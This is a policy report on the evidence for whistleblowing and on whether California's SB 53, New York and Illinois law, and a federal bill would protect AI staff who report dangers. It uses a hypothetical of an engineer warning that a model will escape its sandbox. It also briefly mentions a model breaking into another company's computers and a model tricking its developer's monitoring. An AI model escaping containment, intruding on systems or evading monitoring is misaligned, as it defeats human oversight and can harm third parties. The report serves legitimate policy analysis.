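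Employees exposed 17% of those 152 frauds, more than any other group. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, exposed 14.5%, and journalists and industry regulators exposed 13% each. Auditors exposed 10.5% and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) 7%. Auditors and the SEC have a formal duty to check company accounts and employees don't, yet the two together exposed about the same share of frauds as employees.

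Employees have an advantage because they come across the evidence while doing their jobs, whereas a short seller or a lawyer has to look for it. The study's examples include Northeast Utilities, which ran the Millstone nuclear plant.

The 17% may be too low, because some of the journalists may have had secret tips from employees. The study also applies a strict test of who exposed a fraud first, so it credits the Enron exposure to a regional edition of The Wall Street Journal instead of Sherron Watkins, the executive whom most people remember as the Enron whistleblower. On the other hand, some of the frauds that employees exposed might soon have come out anyway. If half of them would have, only about 8% of the frauds in the study needed an employee to expose them. The study also can't include frauds that nobody exposed, or those that a company quietly stopped after an internal complaint.

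Tips play a much larger role in *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a report by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators. The report covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries that ACFE members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips exposed 43% of the cases, internal audit 15% and management review 13%. Employees sent 55% of the tips, so their tips exposed roughly 24% of all the cases.

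However, the company was the victim in most of these cases. Nine in ten involved someone stealing or misusing the employer's resources, and the median loss was $104,000. A manager who learns that a clerk is inventing invoices has good reason to stop him. In the frauds that Dyck and his colleagues studied, shareholders were accusing the company, and senior managers often had something to hide. The engineer with the leaking sandbox is somewhere between the two, because her manager isn't stealing anything but has something to lose by believing her.

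Tips found more of the frauds in ACFE's data than monitoring did, but found them later. Frauds found through a tip had typically lasted 12 months, compared with 6 or 7 months for those found by surveillance or automated monitoring. Part of the difference may be that software catches simple frauds while people find the complicated ones. ACFE's members chose which cases to submit, so the percentages may not hold for fraud in general.

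### What a whistleblower adds to an investigation

Regulators can demand documents and question staff without a whistleblower's help. In *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions*, Call, Martin and colleagues (2018) tested whether whistleblowers make a difference by comparing American enforcement cases with and without an employee whistleblower. They identified the whistleblowers partly from 934 retaliation complaints that employees filed with the government between 2002 and 2010.

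CFO magazine reports that 22.5% of the 658 cases involved a whistleblower. In those cases, the authorities were more likely to fine the company and impose criminal sanctions on its staff. The average predicted company fine was $30.7 million with a whistleblower and $8.7 million without. Where courts imposed prison sentences, they averaged 41.9 months with a whistleblower, compared with 22.5 months without one.

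The researchers cautioned that a few enormous cases distort the dollar amounts. According to American University's *Benefits of Whistleblower Programs Outweigh Costs* (2014), an earlier version of the study put the gap at $92.88 million, more than four times the later estimate. Whistleblowers may also come forward mainly when the misconduct is serious. The researchers adjusted for the harm done, the intent behind it and many other factors, but they could not adjust for information that only insiders had.

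Much of the benefit came after the regulator had opened a case, so the study is weaker evidence about detection than its results might suggest. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) describes a whistleblower who helped in this way, explaining complicated transactions to investigators and telling them which witnesses and documents mattered. An AI engineer could similarly help an official understand thousands of pages of sandbox logs and find the parts that matter.

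The study covers only cases that ended in enforcement, so it can't show how often regulators ignore a good tip. In the best-known example, which Call and colleagues mention, the analyst Harry Markopolos repeatedly warned the SEC over nine years about Bernard Madoff's investment fraud. Markopolos worked outside Madoff's firm and had to infer the fraud from the firm's implausible returns. The SEC had the power to check his reasoning, but its staff did not do so competently.

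### Whether a busy hotline is a good sign

In favour of internal channels, AIWI cites Stubben and Welch's 2020 study, *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, which linked more internal reports to fewer and smaller fines and lawsuits. The researchers obtained data on nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed American companies. The data came from NAVEX, a company that runs hotlines for other firms, according to an article by Welch in Security Magazine. The researchers saw no names and none of the text of the reports. They compared how heavily each company's staff used the system with the lawsuits and government fines that followed.

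The two researchers' 2018 post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, gives effect sizes from an earlier version of their study. Companies whose use of their internal reporting system was one standard deviation higher had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid 20.4% less in settlements.

The differences are modest, and well-run companies probably both encourage reports and break the law less often. Companies with weak governance or rapid growth used their internal reporting systems less, according to Internal Auditor's *Whistleblower Hotlines*. Frontier AI companies are growing extremely fast, so a board at one of them should be concerned if its hotline receives few reports.

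### How whistleblowers get paid

Congress created the SEC's reward programme in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. A person qualifies by voluntarily giving the SEC original information that leads to sanctions of more than $1 million. She receives between 10% and 30% of the money the SEC collects. The SEC can increase her share if the information was important, she helped with the investigation or she also reported inside her company. It can reduce her share if she waited too long to report, took part in the misconduct or interfered with the company's own reporting system.

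In the year to September 2025, the SEC awarded about $60 million to 48 people. The year before, it awarded over $255 million to 47, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024). One very large case can account for much of such a change, and two people shared about $98 million in 2024. But the SEC also granted a smaller share of claims. According to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments*, it granted about 16% of the claims it decided in 2025, down from about 35%.

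The False Claims Act lets a whistleblower sue on the government's behalf when someone defrauds it, for example by billing the public health insurance programme for treatment that no patient received. The court keeps this lawsuit, known as a qui tam suit, secret while the Department of Justice investigates. If the department takes over the case, the whistleblower normally gets 15% to 25% of the money recovered. If it declines, she can continue alone for 25% to 30%, which an SEC whistleblower can't do.

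### Whether money brings more and better reports

Dyck and his colleagues compared health care with other industries. The government pays for much of American health care, so employees there are far more likely than others to be able to bring a qui tam suit. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care but only 14% in other industries. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for how heavily the government regulated an industry and how hierarchical its companies were.

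Judging from the percentages, the sample contained only about 20 health-care frauds, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. Some other feature of hospitals and drug companies could also explain part of it. But Dyck and colleagues found that a smaller share of lawsuits were weak in health care than elsewhere, whereas critics of rewards would expect the extra money to attract bad cases too.

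In a later study of a larger set of False Claims Act suits, published in 2021, Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos compared parts of the country where federal appeals courts had interpreted the act differently. Whistleblowers could expect higher rewards for similar information where the courts were more generous. In those places, whistleblowers filed more suits, and the Department of Justice investigated the suits for longer and joined a larger share of them. A larger share also ended in a settlement. If money had mainly attracted people with poor evidence, those shares should have fallen.

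Three of the whistleblowers in the sample of 216 frauds received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million. But of the employees whose names became public, 82% said that they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed significantly. The researchers found no sign that the protection against retaliation that Congress added in 2002 made employees more likely to expose a fraud, though their data end in 2004, so they had little time to observe any effect. Still, these results give reason to doubt that a law against retaliation will be enough to make AI employees speak up.

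By 2005 whistleblowers were starting 90% of new health-care fraud cases, according to Health Imaging's *Whistleblowers helped DoJ collect nearly $10B in healthcare fraud cases*. Three-quarters of them worked for the organisation they accused. This is the best evidence that a regulator can come to depend on employees for most of its cases, although it may also mean the government stopped looking for fraud on its own.

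### Motive, delay and noise

Few whistleblowers seem to start out with money in mind, although paying for information makes some people suspicious of the informant. *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies* (2010) reports interviews with 26 people who had brought fraud suits against drug companies, and all of them said that the reward had not motivated them. People prefer to describe themselves this way, however, and more suits were brought where rewards were larger, which suggests that money matters to some. A document can be genuine even if the person who supplies it wants the money, so motive matters much more when a report consists of a judgement that nobody can check.

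Delay is a more serious problem. Suppose a company steals $10 million a year, the penalty equals the amount stolen and the whistleblower gets 20%. She earns $2 million if she reports after one year and $4 million if she waits another. Waiting pays more unless she thinks someone else is at least 50% likely to report first. The SEC discourages this by cutting the rewards of people who delay unreasonably, as it did eight times in fiscal 2025. If it cut her share to 10%, she would gain nothing by waiting the second year.

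Rewards can also flood the regulator with tips. Much of the apparent growth in the SEC's programme came from two people, according to figures from the SEC and the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025).

| Fiscal year | Tips received | From two people | From everyone else |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 18,354 | nearly 7,000 | about 11,400 |
| 2024 | 24,980 | over 14,000 | about 11,000 |
| 2025 | about 27,000 | about 12,000 | about 15,000 |

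The SEC can permanently bar people who make three or more frivolous claims for awards, and it barred five in 2025. But a bar does not stop anyone from sending tips, and the SEC has fewer people to read them, since its headcount fell by 17% that year, according to the law firm Outten & Golden (2026).

Legal protection can also encourage false reports, even when there is no reward. Lydia Mechtenberg, Gerd Muehlheusser and Andreas Roider tested this in a laboratory experiment published in 2020. Participants played employers, employees and prosecutors. Employers could break the law and could dismiss unproductive employees. If an accusation protected the accuser from dismissal, an unproductive employee had a reason to make one up.

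When participants could get protection just by claiming to believe the employer had done wrong, they made more true reports but also more false ones. The prosecutors then became less willing to investigate, which weakened the deterrent for employers. These problems were smaller when protection required that the employer had actually done wrong. But this stricter rule would leave the engineer unprotected if the forbidden connections turned out to be harmless, even though she had good reason to worry.

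The experiment shows why a law that protects whistleblowers needs an authority that can sort true reports from false ones, as the earlier calculation of false alarms also suggested. It does not prove that AI employees would invent dangers to save their jobs. Real employees risk their reputations, and courts that apply a standard of reasonable belief ask for evidence as well as sincerity.

### Whether outside routes drain inside ones

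When the SEC wrote the rules for its whistleblower programme in 2011, companies feared that employees would skip the compliance department and go straight to the government for the money. Business groups wanted the SEC to require internal reporting first. The SEC refused, but it gave employees incentives to report internally. If an employee reports to her company and then to the SEC within 120 days, the SEC treats her report as if she had made it on the day she told the company. If the company investigates and passes its results to the SEC, she can also receive credit for what it found.

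As AIWI's figures suggested, most employees who received SEC awards had raised their concerns with the company or had reason to think it already knew. Crowell & Moring's *2015 SEC Whistleblower Report Highlights Successes and Trends* (2015) summarises figures in which the share was about 80%. In fiscal 2019, seven of the eight people who received awards had reported their concerns to the company, according to the SEC's *2019 Annual Report Whistleblower Program* (2019). Platt (2023) compared the SEC's annual reports in *Going Dark(er)* and found that the agency stopped publishing the figure in 2022 without explanation.

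These figures show that a reward does not stop most successful whistleblowers from speaking to their employer first. They don't show what the others would have done without the programme. They also leave out people who told only their company and were satisfied, because the SEC has no record of them, and people whose tips failed, because they won no award. Stubben and Welch studied companies' internal reporting systems and found no evidence that heavier use of them was associated with more reports to regulators.

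Business groups continue to press for stronger incentives to report internally first. *Proposed Amendments to the False Claims Act* (2020), from the US Chamber of Commerce's Institute for Legal Reform, would cap the reward at 10% for anyone who sued without first using the company's channels. This is milder than forbidding such suits, but it would still penalise an employee who had good reason to think her managers would destroy the evidence.

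A court decision gave employees a clearer incentive to bypass the company. Paul Somers, a vice president at Digital Realty, which owns data centres, reported suspected securities violations to senior managers but not to the SEC, and the company dismissed him. In *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the Dodd-Frank Act's protection against retaliation covers only people who have reported to the SEC. An employee who reports only to a manager must rely on the older Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which requires a complaint to the Department of Labor within 180 days and offers less compensation.

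The SEC received over 4,400 tips in fiscal 2017 and about 5,300 in 2018. The agency said the ruling might have been partly responsible for the increase, according to Crowell & Moring's *SEC Whistleblower Office Reports Record Numbers for FY2018*. But tips had been rising for years, and they fell slightly in 2019, so any effect was probably small. The case still matters for drafting AI laws, because if a law protects only reports to an authority, a careful lawyer will tell the engineer to write to the authority before she speaks to her manager, even if the manager would have fixed the sandbox that afternoon.

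### Theranos and the laboratory downstairs

Theranos was a California company that claimed it could run many medical tests on a few drops of blood. Erika Cheung, who worked in its laboratory, saw its machines fail quality checks and saw colleagues discard inconvenient results. She raised this with the company's president, to no effect, and resigned in 2014. Her colleague Tyler Shultz took similar concerns to the founder, Elizabeth Holmes, and also left. His grandfather George Shultz, a former secretary of state, sat on the board and at first believed Holmes.

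In September 2015 Cheung wrote to the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, the federal agency that oversees clinical laboratories. Its inspectors arrived within days and found failures so serious that in January 2016 the agency warned of an immediate danger to patients. The agency later barred Holmes from running a laboratory for two years. Theranos threw out two years of results from its own machines.

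An inspector had already visited Theranos in 2013 and found only minor problems. According to John Carreyrou, who investigated the company for The Wall Street Journal, Theranos showed the inspector an upstairs laboratory of ordinary commercial equipment, while its own machines were downstairs. The inspector had the legal power to examine those machines but did not know they were there. Cheung knew about them and could explain what was wrong with them.

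The Theranos case is good evidence that an employee's report can make an official inspection far more effective. It is less clear how long the fraud would have lasted without Cheung's report, because Carreyrou was about to publish. He had also talked to former employees, including Shultz. The company's investors and directors had missed the problem for years, although they had much more to lose than Cheung did.

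### The Facebook documents

Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, copied tens of thousands of pages of internal documents before leaving the company in 2021. She gave them to the SEC, Congress and The Wall Street Journal. Some contained research by Facebook's staff suggesting that Instagram made some teenage girls feel worse about their bodies. Facebook replied that the press had taken the research out of context and that many teenagers in the same surveys reported benefits.

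Facebook's researchers had studied these harms before Haugen disclosed them. Her documents revealed how much the company knew, which outsiders could not have learned from using Instagram. An auditor with full access could have found the same studies, but nobody outside Facebook had that access.

No American statute required Facebook to protect teenagers' self-image, so Frances Haugen's lawyers told the SEC that the company had misled investors about what it knew. This gave the SEC a reason to accept the documents, but the SEC has no expertise in adolescent mental health. Facebook paused its plans for a children's version of Instagram within two weeks of the first news articles, so in the short run, public pressure achieved more than the complaint.

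### How much of this applies to AI

A danger from an AI model may lack the features that make fraud easier to act on. Fraud leaves invoices and emails that an investigator can check. It breaks a law, so a regulator knows how to respond, and it usually leads to a penalty that can pay for the whistleblower's reward.

| Subject of the report | Leaves records | Breaks a law | Produces money for a reward |
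| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corporate fraud | Yes | Yes | Often |
| Theranos's faulty tests | Yes | Yes | Little |
| Facebook's research on teenagers | Yes | Disputed | No award known |
| A model that got out of its sandbox | Yes | Sometimes | Possibly, after serious harm |
| A prediction that the next model will escape | Some, such as test results | Rarely | No |

There are fairly good records to back up the engineer's report. An official who receives it can ask for the sandbox log and the messages in which her manager dismissed it. Outsiders may also depend on her more than they would on a whistleblower in a fraud case, because short sellers and financial analysts can study a company's published accounts, but no AI company publishes its test logs. Now that Anthropic's shares trade on the stock market, short sellers could profit from exposing a safety problem there, although they would probably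 need an insider to tell them about it.

Securities law fits AI risks less well. The SEC can act against private companies that mislead investors, as it did when it charged Theranos founder Elizabeth Holmes with fraud. But if an AI company truthfully told investors that its models sometimes escape, the SEC would have no case, however dangerous the escapes were.

Rewards are the least suitable part of the fraud model. California's SB 53 limits civil penalties to $1 million per violation, so even a 30% share would be at most $300,000 for each one, far less than Kokotajlo risked. In purely financial terms, an employee gains from reporting only if

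chance of a penalty × her share × penalty > chance of losing her equity × value of the equity.

Suppose an employee who reports has a 50% chance of losing $2 million in equity, and a 10% chance that her report leads to a penalty of which she would receive 20%. The penalty would have to exceed $50 million for her to come out ahead on average.

Higher penalties would create a worse problem because large penalties mostly follow serious harm. An engineer who reported the sandbox in time to prevent a breach might earn nothing, while a colleague who waited until after the breach could claim a share of a large fine. Courts can sometimes recover the money investors lose when a fraud is reported late, but the harm from a dangerous model may be irreversible.

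A legislature could avoid this by paying a fixed sum for an early report, set by independent experts according to how serious the danger was when the employee reported it. Software companies already do something similar when they pay outsiders who demonstrate a security flaw, as OpenAI did with Hacktron. Experts could judge the sandbox log in the same way, but if they also paid for plausible predictions, they would soon receive more than they could assess.

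An engineer who has only a prediction, such as that the next model will probably escape, could still make it easier to check by describing a test that the company has not run and the result she expects. An official can then ask the company to run it. Without a proposed test, he can do little except weigh her credentials.

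## Does present law protect reports of AI risks?

Most whistleblower laws protect reports that someone has broken a law, so they may not protect an engineer who predicts that an AI model will escape its sandbox. Suppose that in June 2026 she concludes that the sandbox can't hold the more capable model her company will test in July. A contractor who works beside her agrees, but their manager doesn't, so they both write to a government body. At that point the model has not escaped and nobody has broken a law. The company finds out about the report, fires her and ends his contract.

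Whether either of them has a claim depends mainly on where they work. The table applies the same facts to the main laws and to Senator Grassley's bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act.

| Law | Whom it protects | What the person must believe | Who may receive the report | Main remedies | Result in June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | Employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents | The company poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | State attorney general, a federal authority, certain people in the company | Damages, injunction, legal fees | Engineer: yes, if the danger is big enough. Contractor: probably not |
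| California, Labor Code section 1102.5 | All employees | Someone has broken a law | Any government agency, managers | Damages, penalty of up to $10,000 | Neither |
| New York, Labor Law section 740 | Current and former employees, individual contractors | Someone has broken a law, or there is a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Public bodies, supervisors | Reinstatement, back pay, injunction, sometimes punitive damages | Both |
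| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Employees | Much the same as in New York | Government agencies, supervisors | Reinstatement, back pay, damages | Engineer: yes. Contractor: usually not |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Current and former employees and individual contractors | Someone has broken federal law, left advanced AI open to theft, or failed to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages | Neither, because Congress has not passed it |
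| EU Whistleblower Directive | Workers, contractors and others with information from their work | Someone has breached EU law in a listed area, which includes the AI Act from August 2026 | Authorities, the company, and the public under conditions | Compensation and interim relief under national law | Probably neither, unless national law goes further |

### California's SB 53

OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, so California's law matters most. The state already protected reports of illegal conduct, and SB 53, in force since January 2026, extended that protection to some reports of danger. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes the whistleblower provisions as only a partial success.

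To rely on SB 53, the engineer has to be a covered employee, someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A person who tests containment almost certainly qualifies. The definition could be read to cover everyone who works on information security or only the safety staff who deal with catastrophic risks, and LawAI thinks a court may have to decide. A colleague who trains models and learns about the sandbox in conversation with a coworker might have no protection for sending the same letter.

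She also needs reasonable cause to believe that the danger results from a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model helping someone make or release a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

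A leaking sandbox fits the last kind, but the size of the harm is harder to show. Besides writing that the model will get out, the engineer has to explain what it could do next, such as disable the systems of several hospitals.

The threshold is based on how bad a single accident could be, not on the expected harm. Suppose that one flaw has a 90% chance of causing an accident that seriously injures 40 people, and another has a 1% chance of causing one that kills 1,000. The expected number of victims is 36 for the first flaw and 10 for the second. SB 53 would not protect a report about the first flaw, but it would protect a report about the second if a court accepted that a 1% risk is material.

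LawAI worries that employees will stay silent because they can't tell whether a new kind of risk is large enough to qualify, and it points out that no comparable law has such a threshold. An employee doesn't have to prove her estimate, though, because the standard is reasonable cause. LawAI also acknowledges that restricting these reports to people who work on the risks should make the reports better informed. An attorney general with few technical staff would then receive fewer false alarms.

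The engineer would be safer if she could point to a safety commitment her company had broken. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer, one with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. If her company's framework promised a containment check before every test and the company skipped one, it would have broken the law. Any employee could report this to any government agency without having to argue that the risk could harm 50 people. In January 2026, however, LawAI knew of only one company that publicly met the definition of a large frontier developer, OpenAI.

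SB 53 also requires companies to report critical safety incidents to the California Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But a loss of control counts as such an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model tricking its developer's monitoring can also count, under narrow conditions. If a model broke into another company's computers and hurt nobody, as happened at Hugging Face, its developer might not have to report the break-in. An employee who told the state that the developer had failed to report it would then have a weaker claim to protection than she might expect.

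### The contractor, the hotline and the penalties

Contractors have little legal protection, because SB 53 and the rest of California's Labor Code protect employees. LawAI suggests that a contractor who works full time for one company on a long contract could argue that he is really an employee. California law makes this easier to argue, since for many purposes it presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves otherwise. But if a staffing agency employs him, he may struggle to bring a claim against the AI company. SB 53 does not protect people who test models for an independent evaluator.

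Protection also depends on who receives the report. SB 53 covers reports of catastrophic risk to the state attorney general or "a federal authority", and LawAI doubts that this phrase includes members of Congress. An engineer who wrote to Representative Casar, who has been questioning OpenAI about the breach, might therefore lack protection. An engineer who reported the risk only to the Office of Emergency Services might also lack it, even though companies send their incident reports there.

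The engineer could have reported her concern inside the company. Large developers must run an anonymous channel, update the reporter every month, and share reports and responses every quarter with officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. The engineer may use the channel if she acts in good faith, but she is protected from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause for her belief. An employee with a sincere but poorly supported worry could therefore use the channel properly and have no claim if her manager worked out who she was and retaliated. LawAI also notes that SB 53 does not expressly forbid companies from trying to identify the reporter.

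LawAI contrasts a $10,000 penalty for retaliation with a $1 million penalty for other violations of SB 53, and both figures match the statutes. Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code sets a penalty of up to $10,000 per employee for each violation, paid to the employee. The Business and Professions Code sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can seek, for a large developer that, for example, fails to report an incident or makes a false statement about catastrophic risk. Because the $10,000 penalty is for violations of section 1102.5, it may not apply to an engineer who has to rely on SB 53 alone.

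But retaliation can cost the company more than $10,000, because the engineer can sue for damages and legal fees. A judge can also order the company to keep her in her job during the case. The burden of proof favours her as it does nuclear workers. SB 53 also bans contracts that would stop covered employees from making these reports.

By 1 January 2027, the attorney general must publish anonymised totals of covered employees' reports, which will be the first official figures on how often employees use these rights. As Boeing's case showed, a low total would not necessarily mean that there are few dangers.

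### New York and Illinois

In New York, both the engineer and the contractor would have had a good claim in June 2026. Section 740 of the state's Labor Law protects people who reasonably believe that their employer's conduct poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if that conduct is legal. The danger need not threaten 50 people, and LawAI reads the law as covering serious harm to even one. Since 2022 the law has also protected former employees and individuals who work as independent contractors. It counts members of Congress and state legislatures as public bodies, so a letter to one of these politicians counts as a report to a public body.

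Unlike SB 53, the law requires a worker to make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before going to a public body. There are exceptions, such as when the danger is imminent and serious or the worker reasonably fears that the employer would destroy evidence. The engineer has already argued with her manager, so she has probably met this condition. The contractor should put his own concern in writing, because a court may not accept that he took part in that conversation.

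New York's frontier safety law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It imposes duties on developers, so it helps employees mostly indirectly. From that date, an employee who thinks her company has broken the act can report a violation of law under section 740, which is easier than showing a danger.

Sayidali and colleagues describe New York as the exception among states that mostly protect only reports of illegal conduct, but Illinois is also an exception. Amendments to the Illinois Whistleblower Act that took effect in 2025 protect an employee who in good faith reports a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. Illinois's own frontier safety law, SB 315, should give employees there more violations to report, as the RAISE Act does in New York. The contractor would have less protection in Illinois, because the state's whistleblower law excludes most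 people who are genuinely self-employed.

A broad state law that applies to every industry can protect an AI employee better than one written for AI. But an engineer in San Francisco generally can't choose which state's employment law applies to her.

### Federal law as it stands

Federal law might already help the engineer if her company was working for the government. A statute that Congress passed in the defence bill for 2013 protects employees of federal contractors who report misuse of a contract or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. If the July test was part of a federal contract, she could write to the agency's inspector general or a member of Congress. She would struggle to use this law if the company was testing a commercial product that the government might buy later.

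Outside such cases, she would have to show that her warning was also about something federal law covers, such as deceiving investors. The Whistleblower Protection Act would have fit her situation, but it protects only government employees.

### What Grassley's bill would change

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, as introduced, would give the engineer and the contractor the same protection wherever in the country they worked. It uses the "substantial and specific danger" test from the law for government employees. Sayidali and colleagues point out that judges have applied this test for decades without requiring a catastrophe.

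The bill also covers security vulnerabilities, but defines them as lapses that could let someone acquire advanced AI by theft or other means. A model that escapes without anyone acquiring it doesn't clearly fit that definition, so the engineer would rely on the bill's provision about danger.

The bill protects reports about a "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger, not reports about the danger alone. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, call the phrase unprecedented in federal whistleblower law and want Congress to delete it. They argue that a whistleblower would have to prove both the danger and the poor response, and that a company could defend itself by pointing to any response, however superficial. For example, the engineer's manager could say that he read her analysis, asked a colleague to check the firewall and decided to go ahead.

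This objection is partly right. The bill also protects reports of conduct that a person "reasonably believes" to be a violation, so the engineer would only have to show that she had good grounds to think the response was inadequate. A quick look at the firewall would probably give her those grounds. The requirement of an inadequate response does more harm if she goes straight to an authority, because a company that has not heard about a danger can't yet have failed to respond to it. That result contradicts the bill's promise that she may go to a regulator or Congress, though someone who thinks employees should report internally first might welcome it.

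An employee could also be misled about how long she has to act. Gitau and colleagues and Legal 500 both describe a six-year deadline. That deadline applies to lawsuits, but she can sue only if she first complains to the Department of Labor and receives no final decision within 180 days. The bill adopts the complaint procedure of the aviation whistleblower law, which has a 90-day deadline. On a plain reading, an engineer who waited four months to complain would be too late. Congress could fix this by adding one sentence that sets a deadline for the complaint.

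### What double back pay is worth

An employee who won her case would get her job back, twice her lost pay, interest, damages and legal costs. Gitau and colleagues note that courts disagree about whether lost pay includes shares an employee has not yet earned, and that shares make up a large part of pay at AI companies. According to self-reported figures they cite, the median engineer at Anthropic earns about $557,000 a year, 44% to 57% of it in equity.

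Suppose the engineer earns that amount, half of it in equity, and is out of work for a year. If the court excludes equity, her double back pay is

2 × 0.5 × $557,000 = $557,000,

which is exactly what she would have earned by staying silent. If the court includes equity, she receives about $1.1 million. Without a clear rule, the doubling may therefore add nothing, and she could still lose any rise in the value of her shares. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to name equity expressly.

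They also argue that having to compensate one employee would hardly deter a rich company. A payment of $600,000 is 0.01% of the $6 billion that their example company spends on stock compensation in a year. They propose a penalty of up to 1% of worldwide revenue for each violation. For a company with $5 billion in revenue, that would be up to $50 million, or 5,000 times California's penalty for retaliation. A penalty that large may be excessive for a dispute over one employee's bonus, though it is a maximum. They also propose prison terms for individuals who knowingly retaliate, which would give managers a reason to refuse orders to punish someone.

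### Gag clauses, injunctions and going public

Under Grassley's bill, no contract could remove an employee's rights or force her into private arbitration before she seeks relief. But the bill would not forbid companies from putting misleading clauses in contracts. Such a clause would be unenforceable but might still keep an employee quiet, because people who believe a contract binds them rarely go to court to find out. Gitau and colleagues therefore propose copying the SEC's rule against impeding whistleblowers, which would make it illegal to write such a clause or threaten to enforce it. The case for this amendment seems strong, because OpenAI's exit agreements kept people quiet mainly through what employees thought might happen.

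Gitau and colleagues also want the Department of Labor to be able to seek a court injunction as soon as it finds reasonable cause to suspect retaliation, so that the engineer could keep her job while the case continued. The need for this power is less clear than they suggest, because the aviation procedure that the bill adopts already lets the department order an employer to reinstate a worker after a preliminary finding. But courts have disagreed about whether they can enforce such orders under similar laws, so an express power to seek an injunction would still help.

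It would matter most to employees on work visas, who may have to leave the country if they lose their jobs. The bill does not mention immigration. Gitau and colleagues propose letting these employees stay and work for up to two years if they can credibly show retaliation, with renewals while a complaint is pending. Otherwise, an engineer from India could have to leave before she wins her case.

The most contentious amendment would protect some disclosures to the public. Gitau and colleagues admit that American law has no precedent for allowing employees to go directly to the public. They would allow it if an earlier report had brought no adequate action within a reasonable time, if the danger was imminent and serious, or if the employee reasonably believed that using official channels would be futile or would lead to retaliation or the concealment of evidence. Employees still could not disclose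 classified information to the public.

The retaliation part of the exception is too broad. Many employees have good reason to fear retaliation for an internal report, so many could skip every official channel and call a reporter. A narrower exception, only for employees with good grounds to fear that the authority itself would expose or ignore them, would still help people who can't rely on official channels and would be much easier for Congress to accept.

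The bill also doesn't cover some outside evaluators who are well placed to see danger. Someone who tests a model for a nonprofit, under a partnership with the developer, is neither the developer's employee nor its contractor. Gitau and colleagues would protect anyone who receives access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. The history of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act supports this broader coverage. The Act protected employees of public companies, but the Department of Labor read it so narrowly that it dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the person worked for a subsidiary. Congress had to amend the law in 2010.

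### Where Congress stood in December 2026

None of these provisions had become law by the start of December. The Senate referred the bill to a committee in May 2025 and had taken no further action by June 2026, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792* (2026). Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent in September but failed. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session of Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

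Its sponsors could then reintroduce it, and the midterm elections may have improved its chances. Democrats will control both houses in January, with 56 Senate seats, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Three of the bill's six original sponsors are Democrats, so it doesn't depend on Grassley's party keeping its majority. But the law firm Crowell & Moring warns in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) that the scope and timing of any AI law are uncertain with a Democratic Congress and a Republican president.

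In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, proposed nearly the same protections as Grassley's original bill in an amendment to the annual defence bill. This was the quickest route into law because Congress nearly always passes the defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues say the amendment would also cover contractors. Grassley's original bill already covers independent contractors, so the amendment may add protection for people who work for contracting firms. The House and Senate had not settled the final defence bill by 1 December, and the public debate over what to add was more about chip exports to China than whistleblowers.

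A separate proposal in the House would set up an AI incident reporting programme inside the Department of Defense and protect some disclosures to it, according to Mondaq's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026). It would not help an engineer at a private company whose test had nothing to do with the military.

### Whether a federal law could remove state protections

Congress can override state laws on a subject, which lawyers call preemption. The Great American AI Act, a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, contained its own whistleblower protections. For three years, it would also have blocked state laws on how companies build AI models. Obernolte and Trahan then split the draft into several bills and put the safety rules in the FRONTIER Act. Trahan's office told Saxena that the frontier safety laws of California, New York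 and Illinois would be "federalized".

Some whistleblowers would lose more protection than others. New York's section 740 and the Illinois Whistleblower Act would probably survive because they apply to every industry and don't regulate how anyone builds a model. California's section 1102.5 would probably survive too. It covers reports of violations of federal as well as state law, so it could protect an employee in San Francisco who reported that her company had broken the FRONTIER Act.

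SB 53's protection for covered employees is more vulnerable to federal preemption, because it applies only to frontier developers and takes its definitions from the state's AI safety rules. A court could decide that Congress had displaced the protection along with those rules. The engineer would then lose the only California law that protects a warning about a danger that breaks no law, unless Congress passed a substitute at the same time.

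The FRONTIER Act would not clearly give the engineer a legal claim. According to the summary site PolicyRisk, officials would have 180 days to open a confidential channel for reports of critical safety incidents. Confidentiality would make it harder for the company to identify her, but by itself it would not give her a claim if the company did.

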